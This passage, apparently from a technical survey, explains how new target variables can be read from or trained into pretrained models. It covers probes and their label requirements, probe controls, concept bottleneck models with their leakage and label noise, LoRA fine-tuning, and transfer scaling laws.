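A nonlinear head can recover some of that remainder, but it needs labels for its additional weights. In *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) prove that with an accurate representation, the number of labels for a new task grows only with the complexity of the head. A full quadratic head on 1,024 activations has about half a million coefficients, and by the least-squares formula it needs about 5 million labels for the same tolerance. On 20 known combinations of activations, it has 231 coefficients and needs about 2,300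 labels. A quadratic head therefore needs about 12 times as many labels as a linear one on the 20 combinations, and about 500 times as many on all 1,024 activations.

### Measured label curves

Hazenoot and colleagues retrained their probes on random subsets drawn from 1,000 sentences and tested them on 500 others. They compared the probes with a *concept vector*, a direction in the activations used to score sentences, with higher scores for sentences whose activations align with it more closely. With 100 labels, the probe matched or beat a concept vector trained on all 1,000 in seven of twelve pairings of a model with a topic. In three of the seven, the margin was within one standard deviation. The comparison also overstates how well 100 labels work, because the concept vector did worse than the probe in all twelve pairings when both had 1,000 labels.

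The probe's own improvement is more informative. These are its accuracies in percent, averaged over the four models, beside the score for answering "no" to every sentence in the full dataset:

| Topic | Always "no" | 100 labels | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 67.1 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 93.7 | 94.4 |
| Social | 59.8 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 90.2 |
| Governance | 73.1 | 81.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

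Each layer has several thousand activations, so 100 labels could achieve this only if the topics lie largely in strong directions. On governance, the hardest topic, a head trained on 100 labels (about 27 of them positive) beat a constant "no" by only eight points. The last two doublings of the label count each added about one point, averaged over the three topics. Under the least-squares formula, the second gain should have been about half the first. The steady gains are consistent with more labels letting the head use weaker directions, although accuracy is not squared error and the curves have only four data points.

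The best probes, trained on more of the data, came within 0.6, 1.2 and 3.3 points of classifiers that other researchers had fine-tuned for the three topics. Asking the language model a yes-or-no question about the sentence requires no training labels, but it works only for variables that can be described in words. A probe trained on 100 labels matched the performance of the model's answers in eight of the twelve pairings, and one trained on 250 labels did so in eleven. With 1,000 labels, probes outperformed the answers by an average of 6.1 points.

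*The Geometry of Saturation* (Gupta, 2026) examined 49 classification tasks on frozen image features. With features from CLIP and DINOv2, another pretrained image model, extra labels did not stop helping within practical budgets. For each task, Gupta divided the effective number of directions in which activations vary within a class by the number of labels per class, then compared the result with the accuracy gained by doubling the labels. The rank correlation was 0.64, but it fell to 0.32 after a correction for the number of labels. The spread of the activations is therefore only a modest guide to whether more labels will help.

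Broad topics may also be unusually easy for a head to read. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) describes smaller models trained to imitate Pythia-410M, a language model with 1,024 activations per layer. Sarkar and Deka estimate that the smallest, with 128 activations per layer, has room for about 3,400 of the original's 28,700 fine-grained features. Yet the scores of linear probes for six broad properties, such as whether a text is French, legal or medical, changed by only 1.3 points on average, with 4,000 examples for each property. Sarkar and Deka suggest that each broad property draws on hundreds of features, and that enough of them survive. They did not probe for the fine-grained features. If their estimate is right, no head could read a variable that depended on one of the lost features.

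A working probe can do some of the labelling. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) starts from the finding that pretrained language models encode which of two answers people prefer. It trains probes on a small labelled set, uses them to label more data, and fine-tunes on the result. The probes' mistakes become errors in the new labels.

### When a probe misleads

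A probe can score well on a test even if the model does not compute the variable. The probe may have learned from the labels to compute the variable itself, or may be reading something else that varies with it.

Memorisation is the simplest way for a probe to learn a task itself rather than read the answer from the model. A part-of-speech probe could learn that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb" without using anything the model encodes about grammar, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced *control tasks* to detect this. Researchers assign each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, relabel the data to match, and train the same kind of probe again. Because the random labels contain no grammar, the probe's accuracy on them is meant to show how much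 it can memorise. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small nonlinear networks of similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech. On the harder task of predicting which words depend on which, the nonlinear networks were more accurate, and design changes could make them more selective but slightly less accurate. Selectivity also matters to someone who only wants readings of the variable, because a probe that relies on a memorised list of words fails on words outside the labelled data.

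But low selectivity does not prove memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74 percent on random parts of speech, only 20 points below its score on the real ones, although the paper's other tests had ranked it as the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot help with random labels. Each random label depends only on the word's identity, which the representation contains.

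*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) probes language models for geographical knowledge. For continuous variables, it shuffles the target values among the inputs ten times and reports one minus the ratio of the probe's error to its average error on the shuffled data. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than on shuffled values scores 0. Shuffling gives a useful baseline but a weaker test of memorisation, because it leaves no regular link between words and values for the probe to memorise.

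A measure by Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, takes into account how hard it was to reach the final accuracy. Imagine a sender who has to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations, an illustration that *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) uses. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the better it predicts the next label, the fewer bits that label takes. The total is

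$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_t \mid r_t, \theta_{t-1})$$

where $\theta_{t-1}$ stands for the probe's weights after $t-1$ labels. In practice the labels go in blocks, to save retraining. Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no labels. Each takes one bit while the probe is guessing, and about 0.29 bits once the probe is right 95 percent of the time and suitably confident. If the probe reaches that level after 100 labels, the total is about 2,900 bits. If it takes 5,000 labels, the total is about 6,400 bits, although the final accuracy is the same. The description length is in effect a whole label curve added up into one number.

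*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes another version that penalises the probe's complexity directly. It adds the probe's error on the labels to a penalty for how far the distribution over the probe's weights has moved from a starting distribution. A probe that memorises a long list needs very specific weights, which raises the total.

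Neither version can expose a probe that reads a correlate of the variable, because an easily read correlate also gives a short description. Exposing one requires a control that targets the suspected correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes must have used something besides position, because they outscored the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

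With text, the first correlate to check is the wording. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, a probe for moral content that depends on combinations of words must beat a classifier that sees only weighted word counts by at least 10 points. Hazenoot and colleagues' best probes beat a similar classifier by 6.8 points on environmental sentences and 5.7 on social ones, but by only 0.8 on governance, where word choice alone could account for most of the result. For the same task, the comparison can also reverse between languages. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) reports that a nonlinear probe identified question type in English with 97.3 percent accuracy, against 83.6 for the better of two word-count classifiers. In Arabic, the probe reached 85.7 percent and the better word-count classifier 97.4.

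One can also remove the suspected cue and test again. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, looked for features of a frozen language model that detect backtracking, where reasoning abandons one plan for another. The word "wait" often marks such a change, but it also occurs in sentences like "Please wait by the entrance". After they removed the cue words, features computed token by token found fewer than 5 percent of the cases, while features computed from activations averaged over a passage found 66 percent. This test can only rule out cues that somebody has thought to remove. If a correlate agrees with the variable on every labelled input, the labels cannot distinguish the two.

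## Routing predictions through labelled concepts

A *concept bottleneck* is a layer of named, labelled quantities through which a model's later predictions must pass, so changing one of those quantities can change the prediction. A probe only reads the model, so overwriting a probe's estimate of soil moisture would not change the model's weather forecast. A bottleneck usually takes far more labels than a single probe, because one concept is rarely enough to predict anything else well and each added concept needs its own labels.

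### From inputs to concepts to the output

Researchers built early versions of this approach to recognise faces and animals. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) turned it into a general method for neural networks. One layer has exactly one unit per concept, and an extra term in the training error pushes each unit towards its concept's label. In one of the paper's two examples, the network predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, from a photograph of a bird, then uses only those attributes to predict which of 200 species it is.

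Let $g$ be the part of the network that maps an input $x$ to the concepts, and $f$ the part that maps the concepts to the final output, so that the prediction is $f(g(x))$. In *independent* training, $f$ trains on the true concepts. In *sequential* training, $g$ trains first and $f$ then trains on its predictions, mistakes included. *Joint* training adjusts both at once to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

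where $y_i$ is the correct final output, $c_{ij}$ is the label of concept $j$, $L_Y$ and $L_C$ measure the two kinds of error, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With $\lambda$ at zero this is an ordinary network, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches sequential training.

The second example grades arthritis in knee x-rays by way of ten concepts, such as bone spurs. Both examples started from networks pretrained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned them. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a standard network without concept labels and then tried to read the concepts from it with linear probes. Lower is better throughout:

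| Training | Species error | Bird concept error | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard, with probes | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

On birds, the probes made about three times as many concept errors as the bottlenecks. Much of this gap probably arises because the concept labels shaped the whole network in the bottlenecks, but only the probes' weights in the standard network. The bottlenecks raised the species error rate by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but did not make predictions worse on x-rays.

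A user can also change the output by correcting a predicted concept. Replacing two of the ten predicted x-ray concepts with a radiologist's values lowered the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicts concepts and species side by side. Its species error of 16.2 percent was the lowest of all, but correcting its concepts would not change its species prediction. Even with a bottleneck, corrections can fail to help. When $\lambda$ was only 0.01 on the x-rays, the units matched their concepts less well, and putting in the true values made the predicted grades slightly worse.

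### Counting the annotations

The bird photographs come from a 2011 dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds, which has 11,788 images, each labelled for 312 attributes. That makes about 3.7 million labels, each from a single crowdworker. At one second per label, the work would take more than 1,000 hours. The labels were noisy, since one worker might call a belly red and another rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so that if most crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was. They kept only the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species. That left 22,400 separate facts (200 species times 112 attributes). Somebody with a field guide could perhaps have written these down without looking at the photographs.

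Radiologists had to label the x-ray concepts. For most concepts, they had assessed only participants with arthritis, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. The researchers also had to drop eight of the 18 available concepts, which were absent from at least 95 percent of the training x-rays and so had too few positive examples. If a concept appears in one image in a hundred, finding 100 positive examples requires checking about 10,000 randomly chosen images.

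In return, concept labels can reduce the number of examples that the final output needs. For a linear model with $d$ inputs, $k$ concepts and many examples, Koh and colleagues derive the bound

$$\frac{\text{excess error with an independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error without it}} \le \frac{v_C + v_Y\,(k/d)}{v_C + v_Y}$$

Here $v_Y$ is the noise variance of the final output, and $v_C$ is that of the concepts. With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts, $v_Y = 1$ and $v_C = 0.1$, the bound is one tenth. Since excess error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, a tenth as many examples would be enough. But each example needs eleven labels instead of one, so the total number of labels rises by about 10 percent.

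The x-ray results follow this pattern. The sequential bottleneck matched the standard network with about a quarter of the x-rays, but it needed nearly three times as many labels if every x-ray needs all eleven. This is worthwhile when examples are scarcer than labels, for instance when each new x-ray requires another patient and the doctor has to look at the image anyway. The sequential bottleneck had no such advantage on birds.

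Few projects can afford concept labels. Very few real datasets have them, so Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built synthetic test problems for concept bottlenecks in *Measuring What Matters*.

### Labels from other models

One way to reduce the training needed is to keep the pretrained model frozen and fit only the concept layer, with a linear head for each concept. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 2023 method that needed only representative images for each concept. With CLIP as the frozen model, the method could use a concept's name instead of images, because CLIP represents images and text in the same space. When the chosen concepts predicted the output poorly, some designers added unnamed components to the layer to recover accuracy, so the output no longer depended on the named concepts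 alone.

Another way to save on annotation is to have models do it. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues call this the standard solution when human labels are unavailable. A language model lists concepts that seem relevant to the task, and a vision-language model such as CLIP scores how well each image matches each concept's name. These scores serve as the labels.

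Such labels are sometimes poor. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, compared them with a mixed approach that uses a few human labels. It starts with 40 annotated images and adds 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. To predict a concept for a new image, the method (a *Gaussian process*) relies on the annotated images whose representations are most similar. An annotated image with representation $z'$ influences a new one with representation $z$ in proportion to

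$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

where $\rho$ sets how far that influence reaches. The method also estimates its own uncertainty, which determines the concepts that the human annotates next. The table gives the accuracy of the concepts as an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with both missed concepts and false alarms:

| Concept labels | Birds | Faces | Skin lesions |
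|---|---|---|---|
| Human, all training images | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Human, 340 images, network trained from scratch | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Machine only, best of three methods | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Human, 340 images, on CLIP's representation | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Human, 340 images, on DINO's representation | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

For birds, labelling 112 concepts in each of 340 images takes about 38,000 labels, or 1 percent of the original 3.7 million. With DINO's representation, these labels were enough to outperform the bottleneck trained on every image. For faces, full annotation was still clearly better. With DINO on faces and skin lesions, an ordinary linear probe did about as well as the Gaussian process using the same number of labels.

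Machine labels failed on the skin lesions. The three label-free methods ranked images by how likely they were to show a given type of lesion, and scored between 0.50 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. Two of the three used CLIP's matching of images with text. Using CLIP's representation with 340 human-labelled images raised the score to 0.88. CLIP's representation therefore distinguished the lesions, but CLIP could not reliably connect them with their names. To supply labels, a model has to both represent the concept and link it to a description.

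De Santis and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder* to find the concepts a network has learned, rather than guessing them. This second network converts the first network's activations into a list of numbers, most of them zero for any one input, and can approximately reconstruct the activations from that list. Ideally, each number responds to one recognisable concept. The multimodal language model GPT-4.1 receives ten images that strongly activate a given number and ten that don't, and proposes a name for the concept. It then marks the concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images, 25 at a time. The researchers use these labels to train a concept layer on the frozen network.

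Naming each concept cost 2 cents and labelling it cost 14. The 278 bird concepts needed roughly 278,000 labels and cost $44 in total. The 2,648 concepts for ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, cost about $424. When an average of five concepts had to account for 95 percent of each decision, the bottleneck's accuracy was 73.7 percent on birds, compared with 76.7 percent for the original network. It was 72.2 percent against 76.2 on ImageNet, and 72.8 against 79.4 on skin lesions. No human checked whether the concept labels were correct, so these figures measure only the accuracy of the final output, not whether the concepts match their names.

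Concept labels are not needed at all if the designer is willing to choose from what a sparse autoencoder finds. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, begin with a large pool of unnamed concepts and a *teacher*, an ordinary classifier trained on the same frozen model. In each round, they fit the teacher's outputs as closely as possible with the concepts chosen so far, which leaves a matrix $R$ of unexplained differences. They then add the concept with the highest score

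$$s_j = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{c}_j^\top R \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{c}_j \rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{c}_j$ lists concept $j$'s activation on every input. To save time, they score only candidates active in parts of the input that the teacher relies on and the current selection misses. Averaged over six image datasets, 145 concepts came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. For sorting news articles by topic, 94 concepts reached 90.4 percent, the same as a linear probe on all 31,477 active ones. Naming comes last, so the namer has only the selected concepts to examine. The method still needs labels for the final output.

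Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find a concept that is absent from the pool. This limit matters most to a designer who wants a particular variable. A sparse autoencoder offers only variables that a network already represents. Labelling by GPT-4.1 lets the designer ask for any concept by name, but works only if GPT-4.1 already recognises it. The 14 cents then covers only the use of GPT-4.1, not the cost of the pretraining in which it learned the concept. If no existing model represents the variable, the designer has to go back to human annotators or instruments.

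### Concept units that carry other information

A unit can predict its concept perfectly and still carry information about something else, which is called *leakage*. Suppose that any output above 0.5 means "curved beak". Outputs of 0.7 and 0.9 then both mean that the beak is curved, but $f$ can use the difference between them as a clue to the species. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that ordinary training requires each unit to contain its concept but never penalises extra information. Training for the final output rewards the extra information if it helps.

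In one experiment on computer-generated scenes, the model's final output was the shape of an object. The labelled concepts were the object's colour and size, which give almost no information about its shape. An ordinary concept bottleneck still identified every shape correctly and predicted the concepts with 100 percent accuracy, so the information about shape must have passed through the units for colour and size. The same layer also removed 18 percent of the uncertainty about the colours of the floor and walls, and 21 percent of the uncertainty about the orientation, which had no bearing on the task.

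Leakage makes it hard to judge concepts by the accuracy of the final output. De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random words and tested an existing method that looked for each concept only in images of the species assigned to it. The method still came close to the original network's accuracy with one or two "concepts" per prediction. A label that is positive only for one species is nearly a label for that species. A long list of concepts has a similar effect even without such labels, because once there are about as many concept units as activations in the frozen model, a linear layer can reconstruct the activations from the units, whatever the concepts are called. Limiting each decision to a few concepts reduces this leakage but does not eliminate it.

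In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph in the bird benchmark, without the photograph. The best classifier identified the species 37.5 percent of the time, whereas reported accuracies for concept bottlenecks commonly exceed 70 percent. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because the labels are noisy and a photograph shows degrees of colour and shape that a yes-or-no label omits.

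The species-level labels are a large part of the problem. They agree with the original labels for individual photographs in only 82 percent of cases, often because the relevant part of the bird is hidden. A network that recognises the species can predict them all perfectly from memory, without looking at the beak or the wings. To see how much of this happens, Saralajew and colleagues limited each concept unit to a small square of the image and trained it on concepts alone. A linear classifier then predicted the species from the concept scores:

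| View of each unit | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Reducing the view from the whole image to 33 pixels lowered concept accuracy by five points and species accuracy by 29. Much of the information about species had therefore probably come from outside the part that the concept describes, although smaller views also make some concepts harder to recognise. Joint training with the 33-pixel view raised species accuracy to 55 percent and lowered concept accuracy to 71 percent.

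Giving a unit a small view of the image did not ensure that it tracked its labelled concept. With species-level labels, the strongest evidence for head concepts lay near the head 80 percent of the time, but the strongest evidence for body concepts lay near the body only 18 percent of the time. The units often relied on the head instead, because it is distinctive for each species. Training on labels for individual photographs raised the figure for body concepts to 46 percent.

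The audit also covers *concept embedding models*, a popular variant that gives each concept a vector as well as a score. Blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than blurring a random area did. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19 percent of cases, and a user who inspected the scores would have seen almost no sign of what changed the prediction.

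One proposed repair is to round every concept score to yes or no before $f$ receives it. In the scenes with coloured objects, methods that do this dropped from perfect accuracy to about 30 percent, as they should when $f$ receives only colour and size. On birds with species-level labels, rounding removes very little information about the species, since 112 yes-or-no answers can still identify it. In Saralajew and colleagues' test of an ordinary bottleneck, rounding lowered the species accuracy obtainable from the concept scores only from 69.0 to 68.5 percent.

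Almudévar and colleagues instead add a training penalty that pulls a unit towards 3 when its concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, which leaves little variation to encode other information. On the coloured scenes, a weak penalty removed most of the information about floors and walls, but the network still classified every shape correctly. A medium penalty reduced shape accuracy to 32 percent. On birds, the strongest penalty reduced measured leakage from 3.8 to 2.4 percent and species accuracy from 77.6 to 73.5 percent, while concept accuracy fell by half a point.

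Whether the loss of accuracy is worth it depends on the purpose. If the list of concepts is incomplete, good predictions may require some leakage, and Saralajew and colleagues do not treat all leakage as a defect. But a designer who wants the output to depend on one particular variable needs to know that the unit labelled with that variable encodes it and little else.

### Wrong labels

Errors in the concept labels are unusually damaging because every prediction passes through the concepts. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped a random share of the bird concept labels before training. Species accuracy fell by 16.6 points with 10 percent of the labels flipped, and from 74.3 percent to 4.0 percent with 40 percent flipped. Wrong species labels did much less harm. On a second dataset, of animals, accuracy fell by 9.4 points with 30 percent noise,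 compared with 51 points for birds.

Concept accuracy is misleadingly high in these experiments. It fell only from 96.5 to 85.4 percent at the highest noise level, but with 112 concepts this means about 16 mistakes per bird instead of four. Only about a fifth of the bird labels are positive, so a model that always answered "absent" would be right about 80 percent of the time. This imbalance also explains why modest noise matters so much. Flipping 10 percent of the labels changes 2 percent of all labels from present to absent and 8 percent from absent to present, so almost a third of the resulting "present" labels are false, rising to nearly three quarters at 40 percent noise.

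The damage is also uneven across concepts. About 23 percent of them lost more accuracy than average, and for 189 of the 200 species these included all five concepts most important to the prediction. Park and colleagues reduce the harm with *sharpness-aware minimisation*, a training method that looks for weights whose error stays low when the weights change slightly. It raised species accuracy from 50.4 to 54.2 percent at 20 percent noise, but only from 4.0 to 5.0 percent at 40 percent noise. Accuracy also rose by 4.7 points with clean labels, so the method's benefit is not limited to countering noise.

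Their other repair is to have a person correct the concepts the model is least certain about. This works much better if the training labels were clean. With clean labels, correcting every concept brought species accuracy to 99.8 percent. With 40 percent noise, accuracy reached only 53.1 percent, because $f$ had also learned from the corrupted concepts and misjudged the species even when all its inputs were right.

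## Retraining the model's weights on the new variable

Fine-tuning changes what the representation contains, whereas training a head does not. The network can learn to extract information from the input that it used to discard, just as the clerk who noted only the sender of each letter could start noting the length too. Fine-tuning can therefore make the model track variables in the third case of remoteness. The limit set by the data-processing inequality rises from $I(R; Y)$ to $I(X; Y)$, although training may not reach it.

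In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues (2025) compared linear probes with weight updates on one new label, whether a cell in a tumour image is dividing or only looks as if it is. Their larger dataset had about 73,000 labelled cells. Six of the models were pretrained on tissue images, and a seventh, DINOv3, on ordinary web images. With all the training labels, the six tissue models scored 0.83 on average with linear probes and 0.86 with updated weights, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DINOv3 improved more, from 0.68 to 0.78, presumably because its representation contained less of the information needed for the task.

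This evidence is suggestive at best. DINOv3's score varied widely between repeated runs, and the weight updates were trained with randomly altered copies of the images, while the probes were not. All the heads were linear, so some of the gain may also come from features the model already had in a form that a linear probe cannot decode.

### Updating all the weights or only a few

Full fine-tuning, as in the comparison version of Aurora, adjusts every weight. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to some of the network's weight matrices. If $W$ is a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the corrected matrix is

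$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $B$ is $m$ by $r$, $A$ is $r$ by $n$, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank $r$ is small, often between 4 and 64. $B$ starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly as before. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million numbers and a rank-16 correction trains 131,000, or 0.8 percent as many.

Even a rank-one correction $BA$ can make a layer pass on a variable it had discarded. Suppose the variable lies along a direction $u$ in the layer's input and $Wu = 0$, so the layer discards it. If $A$ is $u$ written as a row and $B$ is nonzero, then $BAu$ is nonzero and the variable passes through. A variable that takes many steps to compute is harder, because a rank-$r$ correction can change each matrix in only $r$ directions.

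LoRA mainly saves memory. The usual training algorithm stores each trainable weight along with its gradient and two running averages, which takes 16 bytes per weight at ordinary precision, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. With LoRA, the frozen weights can stay at half precision and take 16 gigabytes, and corrections of the size above add about one more. Both methods also store activations. Ammeling and colleagues adapted models of up to a billion parameters on one consumer graphics card.

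LoRA saves at most about a third of the computation in each training step, by skipping the gradients of the frozen weights. Each step still runs the whole network forwards and passes the error back through most of it.

Its accuracy depends on how much the network has to change. Yang, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design*, pretrained a network to predict air pressure and friction on simplified aircraft wings. They then fine-tuned it on 450 simulated flows around more detailed variants of one NASA reference wing:

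| What the training changes | Trainable weights | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 14.52 million | 0.36% |
| Attention layers only | 2.19 million | 0.38% |
| Rank-16 corrections | 0.24 million | 0.42% |
| Rank-4 corrections | 0.06 million | 0.47% |

The smallest update trained 0.4 percent of the weights and had an error about 30 percent higher than full fine-tuning. But with only tens of samples, training the attention layers alone worked better than training everything, probably because there were fewer weights to overfit. On dividing cells, LoRA came close to its full-data score with a tenth of the training labels. When the researchers trained on one type of tumour and tested on others, the three best tissue models scored between 0.85 and 0.88 with LoRA, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 with linear probes.

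### How much data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, put a number on the data that pretraining saves. They trained transformers of many sizes to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same error from scratch. This is the *effective data transferred*, $D_T$, and it followed

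$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings. For pretraining on text, $k$ was 19,000, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, $k$ rose to 210,000 and $\alpha$ fell to 0.096, while $\beta$ stayed the same.

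For a model with a billion parameters, $N^{\beta}$ is about 2,630. With 300,000 characters of Python, $(D_F)^{\alpha}$ is 9.7 after pretraining on text, so $D_T$ is 19,000 × 9.7 × 2,630, or about 480 million characters. That is 1,600 times the data actually used. The same calculation gives the other entries:

| Pretraining data | $D_T$ with 300,000 characters | $D_T$ with 300 million characters |
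|---|---|---|
| Text | 480 million (1,600 times) | 1.7 billion (about 6 times) |
| Text and other code | 1.9 billion (6,200 times) | 3.6 billion (12 times) |

Pretraining on related data therefore helps most when the new data are scarce. Including other code in pretraining multiplies the saving by almost four with 300,000 characters of new data, but only by about two with 300 million.

The law holds only in what Hernandez and colleagues call the low-data regime, where a model has less than a tenth of the Python they estimate it needs to come within 1 percent of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python. They treat 300 million characters as within this regime when they compare the computation that different models need, so both columns of the table qualify. A billion parameters is near the top of the range they tested. The fit is still rough. For a model with 40 million parameters and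 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a multiple of about 475, while the paper's example gives about 1,000.

Most of the benefit of pretraining on English text must have come from the English, not from stray Python mixed into it. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3 percent of the text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added that much real Python to the pretraining data. If stray Python had explained the benefit, the effective data should have doubled, but it grew 4.5-fold.

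Fine-tuning on so little data takes very little computation. One pass over 300 million characters is just over 1 percent as long as one pass over the 24 billion characters of pretraining text. With the smallest dataset, fine-tuning also needed two to five times fewer passes than training from scratch.

### When pretraining hurts

Pretraining can hurt performance when there is enough new data. Hernandez and colleagues found that, with more than 100 million characters of Python to train on, models with a million parameters predicted Python better when trained from scratch than when pretrained first. Small pretrained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data needed for near-best performance. The researchers call this *ossification*, suggesting that pretraining leaves the weights in a state from which they adapt poorly. They did little to tune the fine-tuning settings, so better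 settings might have removed the effect.

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) found a similar crossover in larger models. They fine-tuned a multilingual model with 2 billion parameters on one language at a time and compared it with models trained on that language from scratch. Fine-tuning was better at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The computation at the crossover grew as the 1.65th power of model size, so a model ten times larger can train on about 4.5 times as many tokens before the pretrained version falls behind. Few target variables will ever have that many labels, so this limit won't matter for most of them.

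The transfer law describes what happens when a model is trained on a new kind of text. A language model that moves from English to Python still predicts the next token, and the correct answers are already in the text. To train a model to predict soil moisture or a diagnosis, somebody has to supply the answers. Hernandez and colleagues tested only one target and say it is unclear how far their findings extend to supervised learning.

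### Distance between the old task and the new one

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted a formula that separates what more pretraining can fix from what it can't. If $p$ is the number of pretraining steps and $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, the loss after fine-tuning is

$$L(p, f) = (A\,p^{-a} + G)\,f^{-b} + E$$

$E$ is the loss that no amount of data can remove. $G$ is the *transfer gap*. As pretraining continues, $A\,p^{-a}$ shrinks towards zero but $G$ stays, and from then on only more fine-tuning data lowers the loss. Barnett fine-tuned 15 checkpoints of a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on small samples of five datasets:

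| Dataset | Transfer gap $G$ | Exponent $b$ | Floor $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies from an invented universe | 2.57 | 0.123 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.126 | 1.37 |
| Company emails | 0.60 | 0.159 | 1.37 |
| Cat genome | 0.55 | 0.228 | 2.68 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.059 | 1.76 |

The invented biographies had the largest gap, as expected, since no real text contains their facts. After the model's full 143,000 steps, the pretraining term for this dataset is only about 0.05, so unlimited further pretraining would remove about 2 percent of the loss above the floor. More biographies would reduce that loss slowly. With an exponent of 0.123, halving it takes about 280 times as much data.

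The cat genome has a smaller gap than the company emails, although the emails were in the pretraining data and a genome is nothing like text. Barnett attributes this to the genome having little structure for a model to learn, which also accounts for its high floor. Similarly, a network quickly reaches the best possible performance on random digits. A small gap may therefore mean that the target is close to the pretraining data, or that there is little to predict. Barnett used a single model size and at most 1,100 data points per run, so the formula may not hold for larger datasets.

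The closest thing to a transfer law for labelled quantities comes from electrocardiograms. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers to detect six conditions in 2.3 million recordings. They then fine-tuned the models on other tasks and fitted Hernandez and colleagues' formula to each task. On three tasks with diagnostic standards like those in pretraining, the exponent on the fine-tuning data was between 1.78 and 2.59. For structural heart disease, which is further from the pretraining labels, it was 0.42.

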